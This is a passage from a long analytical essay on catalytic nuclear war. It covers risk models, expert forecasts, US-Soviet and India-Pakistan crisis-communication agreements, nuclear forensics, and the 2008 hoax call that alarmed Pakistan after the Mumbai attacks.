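Several researchers have tried to put numbers into models of this kind. The simplest attempt, described by Baum and colleagues, is a chain of probabilities by the American engineer Martin Hellman. Hellman counted only three events in fifty years that could have started a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, and one of them did. He had no past cases for the next two steps, so he guessed that such a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon 10 to 50 per cent of the time, and that this would grow into full-scale war 10 to 50 per cent of the time. Multiplying these figures together gives a probability of full-scale war of about 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year.

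Barrett and colleagues built a more detailed model for the United States and Russia. They estimated how often either country would launch because it wrongly believed that the other had attacked. They call this inadvertent nuclear war. That term often refers to unforeseen escalation, but most of what they modeled is war by false alarm. They used a fault tree, a method engineers use for nuclear power plants. It traces an accident back to its possible causes, separating those that must occur together from those that are each sufficient. For each path, they multiplied the yearly rate of false signals by the chance that officers would pass the signal up to the leader and the chance that the leader would then launch. They added up the paths and ran the calculation 10,000 times with inputs drawn from wide ranges.

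The median result was 0.9 per cent a year and the mean was 2 per cent, with 90 per cent of the results between 0.02 and 7 per cent. On the assumption that leaders would launch on a false alarm only during a crisis, the median fell to 0.3 per cent and the range shifted to between 0.001 and 5 per cent.

These ranges are wide because there was little data. Barrett and colleagues took the alarm rates from American records for 1977 to 1983, and assumed that the Russian system behaved the same way and that neither system had changed much in thirty years. They took the rate of crises from Hellman, with the Cuban missile crisis as the one clear case in half a century.

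Barrett and colleagues had almost no evidence for the most important number, the chance that a leader would launch. They began by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely, then adjusted for the occasions on which a leader had faced a serious alarm and held back. They knew of one, in 1995, when the Russian warning system detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a possible submarine missile. With one such case, the average launch probability is one in three, which comes almost entirely from the starting assumption. They acknowledge that the shortcomings of their approach may be most obvious in this estimate.

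The absence of a nuclear war also does little to narrow the estimate of yearly risk. They calculate that 37 years without one rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a yearly risk above about 8 per cent. A risk of 0.9 per cent a year would have given about a 72 per cent chance of getting through those years safely, and a risk of 0.02 per cent would have given a chance of over 99 per cent.

The comparisons between policies are more useful than the totals, because many of the doubtful inputs affect both sides. The median risk fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which gave leaders longer to check a warning. The extra time would also help against a forged warning.

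### The branch with a bomb in it

One branch of the fault tree, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a nuclear terrorist attack for an attack by the other country, comes close to catalytic war. The median estimate was that this would cause an alarm serious enough to reach the leader about once in 1,700 years (0.06 per cent a year), compared with about once a century for ordinary faults. If leaders believed such alarms only in a crisis, the estimate for terrorist attacks fell to less than one in a million a year.

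That last drop, by a factor of about 750, arises because Barrett and colleagues assumed that terrorists do not time their attack to coincide with a crisis. With one crisis every fifty years, lasting about three weeks, a crisis is under way on roughly one day in 850, so an attack at a random moment would nearly always miss it. Almost none of this reduction would apply to a group that already had a bomb and waited for a crisis, although the group might have to hide the bomb for decades if it needed a crisis as severe as the Cuban missile crisis. Barrett and colleagues say that their assumption may be wrong, and that terrorists might also help to bring the crisis about.

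Other inputs probably push the estimate too high. The rate of nuclear terrorism came from a 2005 survey by the American senator Richard Lugar. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and 79 per cent of respondents thought that terrorists would be responsible. No such attack happened in those ten years. Barrett and colleagues suspected that the design of the survey had inflated the answers. The closest published figure for a catalyst with a bomb therefore combines an attack rate that is probably too high with an assumption that removes the catalyst's main advantage, and the two errors can't be assumed to cancel out.

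Baum and colleagues later built a broader model with fourteen routes to nuclear war between any states. They chose not to estimate probabilities because that would require too much guesswork. Instead, they collected 60 historical incidents, and noted that experts disagree about how close such incidents came to war. In one route, a bomb built by a nonstate group explodes and a government blames a rival state. The government might think that its rival carried out the attack, helped the attackers, or should have stopped them, so it might blame the rival even if it correctly identifies the bombers.

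The incidents listed under that route are attempts to obtain nuclear material. In one, the Islamic State pursued "red mercury", a substance that does not exist. These incidents are evidence of interest in a bomb, but not of how a government would react to an explosion.

The model includes four causes of false alarms: military exercises, natural or other nonmilitary events, human error and technical faults. Forgery could be added as a fifth without changing the rest of the model, but there is no historical rate for it. Even a known rate might not mean much, because modellers usually treat false alarms as random events and a catalyst would choose when to act.

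### Asking experts instead

If the records are too thin, researchers can ask well-informed people for estimates. The largest such survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), covered 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions on other subjects. The median participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires. Experts put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045 at 5 per cent, and superforecasters at 1 per cent.

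The survey separated several ways in which a weapon might go off, other than in a test, before 2030:

| Event before 2030 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate detonation | 1% | 0.5% |
| Inadvertent detonation | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Accidental detonation | 1% | 0.05% |
| A nonstate actor acquires a nuclear weapon | 1% | 0.3% |

As in the fault tree, "inadvertent" means that a state wrongly concludes it is under attack and fires in what it believes is retaliation. Spread over the five or six years, the experts' 1.3 per cent is a little over 0.2 per cent a year for the whole world. That is about a quarter of the 0.9 per cent that Barrett and colleagues estimated for the United States and Russia alone. The superforecasters' figure is around fifty times lower than the model's. Superforecasters have a better record than the experts on ordinary questions, but nobody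 has a record of forecasting inadvertent nuclear detonations. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with the middle half of their answers on inadvertent detonation ranging from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

Williams and colleagues also asked experts how one event would change the chance of another, which bears on whether a third party with a bomb could provoke a war. The median expert thought the risk of a catastrophe would double if a nonstate group acquired a nuclear weapon and triple after an inadvertent detonation. An accidental detonation left the median forecast unchanged, and about 15 per cent of participants lowered their estimate, some because they thought the shock would push governments to make their arsenals safer. The participants evidently did not expect one unexplained explosion to lead straight to war, and Kahn took the same view of a lone bomb.

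The median expert thought a secure network for the leaders of all nuclear states to reach each other in a crisis would cut the risk of catastrophe by a quarter, but gave it only a 15 per cent chance of being built.

The survey's categories do not separate provoked wars from other wars. If leaders fired back after a forged missile warning, or after an anonymous bomb they blamed on a rival, the war would count as inadvertent, as would one caused by a faulty chip. If forged messages convinced leaders that an attack was coming and they struck first, the war would not fit any category well. They would not believe they were already under attack, as the definition of "inadvertent" requires, or be acting on accurate information, as "deliberate" requires. The forecasts therefore cannot be used to calculate how much of the risk comes from third-party provocation.

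## What governments did about the danger

The models of nuclear risk rely heavily on guesses. Governments had more information, such as knowledge of their own false alarms and the weak points in their own forces, but they seldom estimated the danger numerically. Instead, they made a series of agreements about what each would tell the other after an unexplained nuclear event.

The first of these was the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive, and the Soviet government had resorted to broadcasting one over the radio. The hotline carried typed text rather than speech, so neither leader had to depend on a hurried interpreter. No such direct link had existed when Schelling wrote in 1960. The two governments agreed that it was for emergencies but did not settle what they would have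 to report.

### The 1971 agreement

The introduction to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) traces the agreement to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the negotiations over limits on U.S. and Soviet nuclear forces. Early discussions showed that both sides were worried about accidental war, so the delegations set up one working group on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and another on improving the hotline. The governments signed both resulting agreements on 30 September 1971, eight months before they first agreed to limit their missiles.

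The department lists technical malfunction, human failure, a misinterpreted incident and unauthorized action as the causes for concern. It does not mention third parties, but several articles cover incidents they cause, because the duty to report depends on what a government sees, whoever is responsible.

Under Article 2, each government must immediately notify the other of any accidental, unauthorized or "other unexplained incident" that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. A nuclear bomb of unknown origin in an American city would qualify. If the weapon belonged to one of the two countries, as a stolen one might, that country would also have to make every effort to disarm or destroy it.

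Article 3 comes closest to addressing a forged warning. Each government must report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, and any signs of interference with those systems or their communications, if these could create a risk of war. This promise is awkward to keep because an American officer who found somebody tampering with a radar would suspect Moscow first, yet Article 3 would require Washington to tell Moscow. The two governments could then quickly work out that a third party was involved if Moscow was innocent, but if Moscow was responsible, Washington would have told an attacker that the attack was working. Each government also decides for itself whether an event is serious enough to report, and the agreement provides no way to verify compliance.

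Article 4 requires each country to notify the other before any missile launch that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. It applies only to the two countries' own missiles. Advance notice leaves warning crews with fewer unexplained launches to assess, though an unannounced missile may then look more threatening.

In any other unexplained nuclear incident, Article 5 obliges each government to act in ways the other is less likely to misread. Either may also send or request information if it thinks this worthwhile. This is close to what Schelling had recommended, except that he also wanted governments to invite observers. Urgent messages go by the hotline. The agreement has no expiry date.

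The Soviet Union had wanted more than this. In 1970 its negotiators privately suggested that the two countries agree to act together against any third nuclear power that planned or carried out a provocative attack. The Nixon administration saw this as a pact against China, with which it hoped to open relations, and refused. The proposal is the clearest sign that deliberate provocation, and not just accidents, came up in these talks. But Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, so the Soviet Union had good reason to want American support whether or not it feared a catalytic attack.

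### What a message can prove

A hotline lets an innocent government deny responsibility, but a guilty one can do the same. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that his rival caused an explosion. If an innocent rival would certainly deny it and a guilty one would deny it nine times in ten, a denial lowers the leader's estimate only to 47 per cent.

A rival's behaviour is better evidence than its messages. Suppose the rival leaves its bombers on the ground where satellites can see them. If an innocent government would always do this, and a government in the middle of an attack would do it only one time in ten, the leader's belief that the rival is attacking falls to 9 per cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the vague duty in Article 5 to avoid being misread may be worth more than the precise duties to send messages. The vague duty is also the hardest to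 fulfil, because a government that has just lost a city will want its own bombers in the air.

### From a third power to a terrorist bomb

In June 1973 the two countries signed a broader agreement on preventing nuclear war. Article IV, in the text kept by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, commits them to consult urgently, including when relations between other countries appear to risk a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. This fits Kahn's desperate country, which drags larger powers into its own war, better than it fits an anonymous attacker. Henry Kissinger, the American national security adviser, had regarded the first Soviet draft as a manoeuvre to make the United States renounce the use of nuclear weapons, and he later doubted whether the agreement had been worth the effort.

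By then American strategists worried less that another state would provoke a nuclear war between the superpowers. Hayes attributes this to the growth of the superpowers' arsenals, which could devastate China in return for any attack. The Soviet proposal of 1970 suggests that Soviet leaders stayed worried for longer, or at least still found the worry useful in diplomacy. Hayes adds that the idea of catalytic war gave both countries a reason to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, partly because they feared that some state might sponsor nuclear terrorists.

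Hermann's *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations* traces the next step to 1982, when the American senators Sam Nunn, John Warner and Henry Jackson proposed a joint crisis control centre. An amendment by Nunn that year called on the defense secretary to study whether such a centre could share information and monitor nuclear incidents. In one version of the plan, the staff would also have prepared responses to terrorists and other third parties. That would have gone well beyond the 1971 agreement, because the two countries would have planned in advance how to respond to a bomb that neither had set off.

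The governments settled for much less. On 15 September 1987 the American secretary of state, George Shultz, and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed an agreement to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, which opened the following April. Hermann calls the result a "pale version" of the original proposal, with centres that were little more than posts for exchanging text and graphics by satellite. They mainly carried information the two sides had already agreed to exchange, including the launch notices required by Article 4 of the 1971 agreement. A further agreement in 1988 added more launch notices. The governments dropped the idea of examining possible crises together. The Soviet government said it would rather use ordinary diplomatic channels even for some routine notices, such as those about military exercises.

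Hermann thought other measures did more for stability. In December 1987 the two countries agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, including the American Pershing II, which could have destroyed much of the Soviet command system from West Germany with little or no warning. The United States was also spending heavily on its own command system, because officials had realized that a small nuclear attack, or even sabotage or jamming, might disrupt it in a crisis. Both measures were meant to make it less dangerous to wait, which protects against a false warning from any source, though neither was aimed at third parties. But Hermann cites a study which found that the new American emergency radio network was not meant to survive a deliberate attack.

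According to Hayes, fear of a catalytic war returned "with a vengeance" when the Soviet Union collapsed and several new states suddenly had nuclear weapons on their territory. India, Pakistan and North Korea added to the fear. American and Russian officials used diplomatic, military and private channels to discuss the danger of a nuclear attack by a third party, such as a terrorist group.

In *Real or Fictional Events?*, a speech published by the American broadcaster PBS, Nunn (1998) was still asking whether Russia or the United States could accurately detect the origin of a nuclear strike by a third country or terrorists. He also asked whether the Russians would know that the attack had not come from America. He gave no answer. By then he had left the Senate, but he had chaired its Armed Services Committee and would hardly have put the question that way if he had known of a dependable system.

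He suggested adding a full-time team of American and Russian military experts to the centres to plan a coordinated reaction, much as the earlier plan had envisaged. He also proposed a joint warning system to track launches by third countries, which China, Britain and France might later join. He reasoned in part that Russia's satellites and radars were decaying, and a Russian mistake could kill Americans. Launch notices alone would not prevent such a mistake. Nunn recounted that the Russians found a misplaced notice of the 1995 rocket launch from Norway days after the launch had caused an alarm.

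For a few weeks around New Year 2000, Russian and American officers sat together in Colorado, watching for false alarms caused by computers that might mishandle the date. Later that year the two countries' presidents agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow for sharing warning data, but it never opened.

### Tracing a bomb after the explosion

If the explosion is real, governments can look for evidence of where the bomb came from through nuclear forensics, the analysis of nuclear material, including debris from an explosion. Seismic stations and satellites can establish the time, place and rough size of an explosion within minutes or hours. Ground teams and aircraft fitted with filters then collect debris, and laboratories measure its isotopes, which are forms of the same element with different masses.

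The isotopes show whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium. The proportions of plutonium isotopes depend on the kind of reactor that produced the plutonium and how long the fuel stayed inside. Other traces give clues to the bomb's design. Analysts compare this evidence with what they know about each country's materials and weapons, but that knowledge is incomplete because nuclear states do not give samples to their rivals.

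The United States first used debris to detect a foreign bomb in 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon on 29 August, an American aircraft collected debris on 3 September, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September, after scientists had reviewed the evidence. Laboratories are now faster, but they still have to wait for samples. A first result might take days, and one that analysts are confident in might take weeks.

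Analyzing the debris from a nuclear explosion can correct a mistaken assumption, which the victim of a catalytic attack would need to do. American intelligence expected China's first bomb, tested in 1964, to use plutonium, but the debris showed that the fuel was uranium. Identifying the fuel does not identify the attacker, however. If thieves stole a Russian warhead and set it off in an American city, competent forensic work would point to Russia. Investigators would need other intelligence to discover the theft, and an early laboratory result, if leaked to the press, might make it harder for a president to wait for that intelligence.

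Forensic work is also useless against a forged message or missile warning, because neither leaves debris. Even after a real explosion, the results come in time only for a country whose forces are safe enough to let it wait, so the countries that are easiest to provoke are the least able to benefit.

Forensics may still discourage a state from supplying the bomb. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, President George W. Bush warned that the United States would hold it fully accountable if it passed nuclear weapons or material to other states or groups. That threat is credible only if investigators can trace the material to its source. The threat also gives a government a reason to guard its stocks.

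### How much the agreements prove

Governments evidently considered an unexplained nuclear event possible enough to prepare for, and they kept working on the problem through changes of leadership and very bad periods in their relations. Their preparations are weak evidence that such an event was likely, because even a government that thought the danger remote would have reason to install a hotline. Suppose that a hotline costs ten million dollars a year, that a nuclear war would do ten trillion dollars of damage, and that the line would prevent one such war in ten. It would then be worth buying if the chance of war was more than one in 100,000 a year.

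Governments mostly declined to set up joint staffs or share warning data, which would have meant giving up some secrecy. Their refusal may mean that they did not consider a third-party attack a leading danger, but governments also refuse such arrangements because they distrust each other. A military that fears its rival will not readily reveal how its sensors work, however much it worries about terrorists.

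The danger from third parties is also hard to separate from the other dangers the agreements covered. Faults, accidents and unauthorized launches would have justified nearly all the agreements on their own. Only the Soviet proposal of 1970 and the unrealized plans for joint action against terrorists were mainly about third parties.

### The channels in the 2020s

The American and Russian channels have outlasted most of the arms control they were built to support. In 2013 the two governments extended the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to messages about cybersecurity incidents, which gave them a way to ask about an intrusion that a third party might have disguised. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. The suspension ended a large exchange of data about missiles and bombers, and the treaty expired in February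 2026. But Russia said in 2023 that it would keep giving notice of launches under the 1988 agreement, and in November 2024 it used the risk-reduction channel to warn the United States shortly before firing a new type of missile at Ukraine.

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but they have no equivalent of the 1971 agreement. China has cut off contacts during disputes. It cancelled several military dialogues in 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, agreed to resume them in 2023, and suspended talks on nuclear arms control in 2024 over American arms sales to the island. That September it gave the United States some notice before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific. No agreement between them required this, so Washington cannot count on notice in future.

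Hayes observes that most nuclear states share few "rules of the road". Hermann's list of proposals from the 1980s included a rapid communication network that could link several capitals in a crisis. Experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues in 2024 thought a similar network was unlikely to be built.

India and Pakistan have more formal arrangements than the United States and China. Their military operations chiefs have a hotline, which they used to arrange the ceasefire of May 2025. The two countries agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992. In 2005 they agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but the agreement does not cover cruise missiles. India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022 and took two days to acknowledge the mistake publicly.

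In 1998 Nunn suggested offering India and Pakistan a jointly staffed warning centre that would use American satellites and ship-borne radars. He described neighbours that had neither weapons able to survive a first strike nor a sophisticated warning system, and whose generals might tell a prime minister to launch or lose the nation. The centre was never built. In a memorandum signed at Lahore in 1999, the two countries promised to notify each other of any "accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident" that could lead to nuclear war, wording very close to Article 2 of the 1971 agreement. But when they turned this promise into a formal agreement in 2007, they limited it to accidents involving their own nuclear weapons. The agreement would not cover an anonymous explosion or interference with either country's warning systems.

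## Incidents in which outsiders pushed nuclear rivals towards conflict

The leaders of India and Pakistan also lacked a dependable way to reach each other in a crisis. On 28 November 2008 a man pretending to be India's foreign minister telephoned Asif Ali Zardari, the president of Pakistan, and threatened him with military action. Zardari believed him, and Pakistan put its air force on alert. This is the clearest known case of someone apparently trying to set two nuclear powers against each other, although accounts of the caller's identity still conflict.

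### The call to President Zardari

Two days earlier, ten gunmen had begun attacks in Mumbai that killed more than 170 people. India blamed Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan. *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) quotes Mahmud Durrani, then Pakistan's national security adviser, recalling that the leadership saw a "50-60 percent chance" of Indian military action. Yusuf later held the same post, and the study describes the crises mainly from Pakistan's side.

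According to Dawn, the Pakistani newspaper that broke the story a week later, the president's staff should have taken down the caller's number and message, consulted the foreign ministry and Pakistan's diplomats in India, and then called back. With tension over Mumbai so high, some senior staff skipped these steps and transferred the call. Zardari was conciliatory, but the caller ignored this and threatened military action unless Pakistan acted immediately against the people supposedly behind the attacks.

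Officials called the prime minister back to Islamabad from Lahore. They sent the air force chief's plane to Delhi to collect the foreign minister, Shah Mehmood Qureshi, who had been visiting India when the attacks began. On Saturday morning fighter jets carrying live ammunition patrolled over Islamabad and Rawalpindi. Security officials told journalists that the next day or two would be critical and that Pakistan might move tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. A diplomat who knew about the calls told Reuters, in a story carried by RFE/RL, that Dawn's report was true.

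American officials told researchers from the Stimson Center, a Washington research organization, that they had feared Pakistan might strike first to forestall an Indian attack. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, could not reach the real foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, by phone. She began to wonder whether he was avoiding her because India was preparing for war, as the hoax had suggested. When they spoke, Mukherjee denied having called Zardari and asked whether he would be in Calcutta if he were about to start a war. By late Saturday evening, about 24 hours after the hoax, the alarm had largely passed.

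Pakistan could have checked the call more quickly by asking Qureshi, who was still in Delhi and had spoken to the real Mukherjee by telephone that same evening. His account of that conversation would probably have raised doubts about the second call.

### Who was on the line

The Pakistani government at first insisted that the call was genuine. Its information minister, Sherry Rehman, said that it came from "a verified official phone number" of India's foreign ministry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008). The Washington Times (2008) reported that two other Pakistani officials named Mukherjee as the caller. Mukherjee denied making the call in his *Statement by External Affairs Minister* (2008) and accused people in Pakistan of using the affair to divert attention from the Mumbai attacks. The Indian newspaper The Hindu, as quoted by Dawn, reported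 without naming a source that Indian diplomats suspected Pakistan's military intelligence service of spreading disinformation.

American diplomats in Delhi needed several days to satisfy themselves that Mukherjee had not called, because an Indian foreign ministry official had mistakenly backed up the hoax. She told them on 1 December that the call had taken place and corrected herself only two days later, according to their cable of 4 December, reproduced in Scoop's *Mumbai Terror Attacks*. The ambassador guessed that talking points prepared in case Zardari rang had misled her.

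A year after the call, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* reported that investigators said the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant whom Pakistan was holding in Hyderabad jail over the 2002 murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. They said he wanted to raise tensions between the two countries. Using a secret mobile phone with a British SIM card, he first rang Mukherjee's office and posed as the president of Pakistan, but the Indians began checking and told him that the minister would call back. He then got through to Zardari and to Pakistan's army chief, General Ashfaq Parvez Kayani. He also tried to reach Rice, but her staff stopped him.

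The Stimson Center adds that the same man tried to reach President George W. Bush through the White House switchboard. If these accounts are right, a prisoner tried to deceive both India and Pakistan by telephone in one night, and routine identity checks stopped him in Delhi and Washington. The investigators concluded that the call from the Delhi number was the Indian ministry's own attempt to check on the supposed Pakistani president, so India's precaution may have given Pakistan its best evidence that the threat was real.

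There are reasons to doubt the report. The Pakistani army's spokesman found it unbelievable. A prisons official confirmed that Sheikh had been caught with phones and SIM cards, but not that he had made the calls. The timing is also odd. According to Dawn, the investigators reached their conclusion within hours, and intelligence agents raided the jail on the morning of 29 November. Yet more than a week later Rehman was still saying that the call came from the Indian ministry. Perhaps nobody had told her, or the government preferred to keep blaming India. Yusuf and Zeb accept that the caller was a jailed militant, whom they describe as a member of Al Qaeda.

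Rice's memoirs, as quoted by Rediff (2011), offer a different explanation. Mukherjee told her that Qureshi had misunderstood some stern words. Mukherjee had said that the Pakistanis were leaving India "no choice but to go to war". But in the American cable, the Indian official says that Mukherjee read from agreed talking points and made no threats, and that Qureshi had reportedly confirmed this in public.

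If Rice's version is accurate, part of the alarm was unintended, because Mukherjee had given a real warning and Pakistan took it too literally. But this cannot fully explain the alarm. An Indian journalist recalls in Dawn's *WikiLeaks and me* that on the afternoon of 29 November Zardari asked him to advise India's foreign minister "not to ring and threaten people". India's most senior diplomat also discussed the hoax calls to the State Department with the American ambassador that day, according to cables described in The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*. Most likely, a tense real conversation and a hoax call took place on the same evening, and each made the other more believable.

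### Why the hoax worked, and where it stopped

The caller did not need to be very convincing, because Pakistan's leaders already thought an Indian attack was more than 50 per cent likely, although they had in mind some kind of military action rather than a nuclear strike. The leader in the earlier example of a warning in a crisis started at one per cent. Suppose Pakistan's leaders started at 55 per cent, and such a call was only twice as likely if India was planning to attack as if it was not. The call would have raised their estimate to 71 per cent.

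He also chose to impersonate someone who might plausibly have made such a threat. An American diplomat told the Stimson Center that Mukherjee was pressing for a military response while India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, urged restraint. Anyone fooled by the impersonation would also attribute the threat to India, because Mukherjee was its foreign minister.

The chain broke at the fourth link, the decision to act. Pakistan prepared to defend itself but did not attack, and neither country made a nuclear threat during the crisis. Yusuf and Zeb say that India and Pakistan keep their nuclear forces several preparatory steps away from use. They found no public evidence that Pakistan had begun those steps in any crisis they studied. If a forged threat were sent to a country with missiles ready to launch, there would be fewer points at which escalation could stop.

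It is hard to know how frightened Pakistan's leaders were. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the weaker of the two countries has reason to play on fears of nuclear war, and Yusuf and Zeb agree that Pakistan's messages in these crises were largely meant to make Washington restrain India. Zardari would have telephoned the Americans whether the call terrified him or he saw a diplomatic use for it. His remark to the journalist, made in passing at the end of a conversation about something else, suggests that he believed the threat. The briefings for the Pakistani press suggest that his officials also wanted the alarm to be heard abroad.

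The tension lasted for a month after the hoax. In early December the US senator John McCain caused new alarm when he visited the region and appeared to tell Pakistani leaders that India would attack and that Washington could not prevent it. Pakistan replied, through the head of the American armed forces, that it would retaliate immediately. Checking McCain's identity would not have helped, because he was who he said he was, but it was unclear whether Washington had approved his message. On 12 and 13 December Indian jets crossed into Pakistani airspace, and Pakistan publicly accepted India's explanation that they had strayed.

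### Militant attacks on India

The gunmen in Mumbai did far more than the hoax caller to bring India and Pakistan close to war. Militants have caused several such crises since both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

| Attack | Furthest military response | What ended the crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indian parliament, December 2001, and an army camp, May 2002 | India mobilized nearly 800,000 troops and planned attacks that it did not carry out | American diplomacy and Pakistani action against militants |
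| Mumbai, November 2008 | Both countries put forces on alert | Indian restraint, American diplomacy and a Pakistani crackdown on Lashkar-e-Taiba |
| Uri army camp, September 2016 | India said its special forces had raided Pakistani-held Kashmir | Pakistan denied that the raid had happened |
| Pulwama, February 2019 | Each country launched air strikes, and India reportedly prepared missiles | Pakistan returned a captured Indian pilot, after American pressure on both sides |
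| Pahalgam, April 2025 | Four days of missile, drone and artillery attacks | A ceasefire brokered by the United States |

The military responses have become more violent. In 2002 almost a million Indian and Pakistani troops spent ten months ready to fight, according to Krepon's *Terrorism in India*, but neither government ordered an attack. In 2019 Indian aircraft bombed a target in Pakistan proper, outside Kashmir, for the first time since the 1971 war. In May 2025 the two countries fired missiles deep into each other's territory for the first time since they became nuclear powers, according to Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025). The fighting killed about 70 people.

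Nuclear threats have become rarer over the same period. During the first crisis, the general in charge of Pakistan's nuclear weapons listed four situations in which it might use them: losing a large part of its territory, losing much of its army or air force, economic strangulation, and political collapse or large-scale subversion caused by India. According to The Express Tribune (2011), Rice wrote that India had moved nuclear-capable missiles to its western border, and that in December 2001 the CIA thought India was heading for war while the Pentagon disagreed. Pakistan tested three nuclear-capable missiles within four days in May 2002. In 2025 Pakistan's prime minister called, then cancelled, a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons.

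Yusuf and Zeb suggest that both countries have grown more confident that nuclear deterrence will hold. That may be right, but this confidence also seems to have made them think they can safely use more force. An attack that once led to troop movements can now lead directly to missile strikes on air bases, which leaves fewer steps between an outsider's provocation and nuclear war.

### Slow to start, quick to escalate

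India waited 12 days after the Pulwama attack and 15 days after the Pahalgam attack before striking Pakistan. Pakistan also took time to respond in 2019. Indian aircraft bombed it at night, using a type of plane that Pakistani officials believed could carry nuclear weapons. Pakistan's leaders still waited for daylight to see what had been hit before deciding how to respond.

Once the shooting began in 2025, the two governments had much less time. On 9 and 10 May India hit Pakistani air bases, including one in Rawalpindi, where Pakistan's army has its headquarters, and Pakistan attacked air bases in India. Each government said it was responding to the other's escalation, and the militants who had killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam two and a half weeks earlier no longer had any part in events.

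India and Pakistan still disagreed about who was responsible for the Pahalgam attack when fighting began two weeks later. India immediately blamed militants based in Pakistan. The Resistance Front, a little-known group that India regards as a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed the attack and then withdrew the claim. Pakistan denied any connection and offered to take part in a neutral investigation, which India dismissed as insincere because of what had happened after earlier attacks.

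Investigators had much better evidence after the 2008 Mumbai attacks. Someone emailed Indian media a false claim of responsibility from an unknown group, the "Deccan Mujahideen", and foreign experts speculated for a time about who its members were. But Indian police had captured one of the gunmen alive, and with him as a witness, investigators established within days that the attackers belonged to Lashkar-e-Taiba and had come from Pakistan.

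Even when the group behind an attack is correctly identified, people can still disagree about whether a state was responsible. The suicide bomber at Pulwama was a young Kashmiri from a nearby village who belonged to Jaish-e-Mohammed, another militant group based in Pakistan. Miller (2019), writing for the International Crisis Group, argued that Pakistan had created an environment in which Jaish could operate against India, and that this could fairly be called deliberate policy whether or not a particular attack could be linked to Pakistani decisions. Pakistani officials hinted that India had staged the bombing.

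Since May 2025 India has said that it will answer any terrorist attack by striking Pakistan, and that it will not distinguish between militants and their sponsors. Crisis Group wants India to drop this doctrine. The policy is meant to discourage Pakistan from supporting militants, and it may do so, but it also makes it easier for a third party to provoke a war. Such a group would not have to forge evidence of Pakistani involvement if India were already committed to holding Pakistan responsible. Yusuf and Zeb think a global terrorist organization could realistically create a crisis between the two countries.

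In 2016, after India announced its raid across the Line of Control, the informal border in Kashmir, Pakistan insisted that no raid had taken place and took foreign ambassadors to see the site. Because it had officially suffered no attack, Pakistan was under less pressure at home to retaliate. The denial kept the peace that autumn, but an Indian journalist quoted by Yusuf and Zeb thought Pakistan's failure to respond had encouraged some Indian officials to believe they could carry out such attacks safely. Pakistan could not deny India's next strike because it was too large and too public.

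In every serious crisis, India and Pakistan have relied on the United States to carry messages between them. In 2019 India turned down an attempt by Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, to telephone his Indian counterpart, Narendra Modi. The United States nearly stayed out of the 2025 conflict. After the first Indian strikes, Vice President J.D. Vance called it "fundamentally none of our business", and the administration changed its mind only when it received intelligence that the fighting might soon get much worse. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, then told each side that the other was willing to stop. Without American involvement, the two governments would have had to find this out for themselves, and they had no high-level private channel.

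### What the militants wanted

A militant attack is catalytic only if the attackers meant to make India and Pakistan fight. Lashkar-e-Taiba was founded in 1989 to end Indian rule in Kashmir, according to the Virginia Gazette (2019), and Jaish-e-Mohammed has a similar aim. After the Pulwama bombing, Singh asked in *Kashmir attack* whether Jaish was pushing the two countries to the brink of war. Jaish may have been willing to risk war. But a nuclear war would devastate Kashmir and Pakistan, where these groups live and recruit, so they have little reason to want one.

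Many attacks may have had the more limited aim of stopping India and Pakistan from making peace. The Stimson Center describes militants in Pakistan as "spoilers" who have acted when relations were improving. Talks had gone on for several years before the Mumbai attacks, and Khurshid Mahmood Kasuri, Pakistan's foreign minister for much of that time, later claimed that the countries had been close to signing a comprehensive agreement. India suspended the talks after the attacks, so the attackers may have achieved this aim without starting a war.

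Another possible aim was to draw Pakistani troops away from the Afghan border. Unnamed Indian officials quoted in Oneindia's *'Ghazwa-e-Hind' by JeM brought Indo-Pak on brink of war twice* said that Jaish attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001 to help Osama bin Laden escape from Tora Bora, in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Pakistan did move troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one as the crisis grew, while American forces were trying to trap fleeing Al Qaeda and Taliban leaders. Such a plan could therefore have worked, but the troop movements do not show that it existed, and Indian officials had an interest in linking an anti-Indian group to Al Qaeda.

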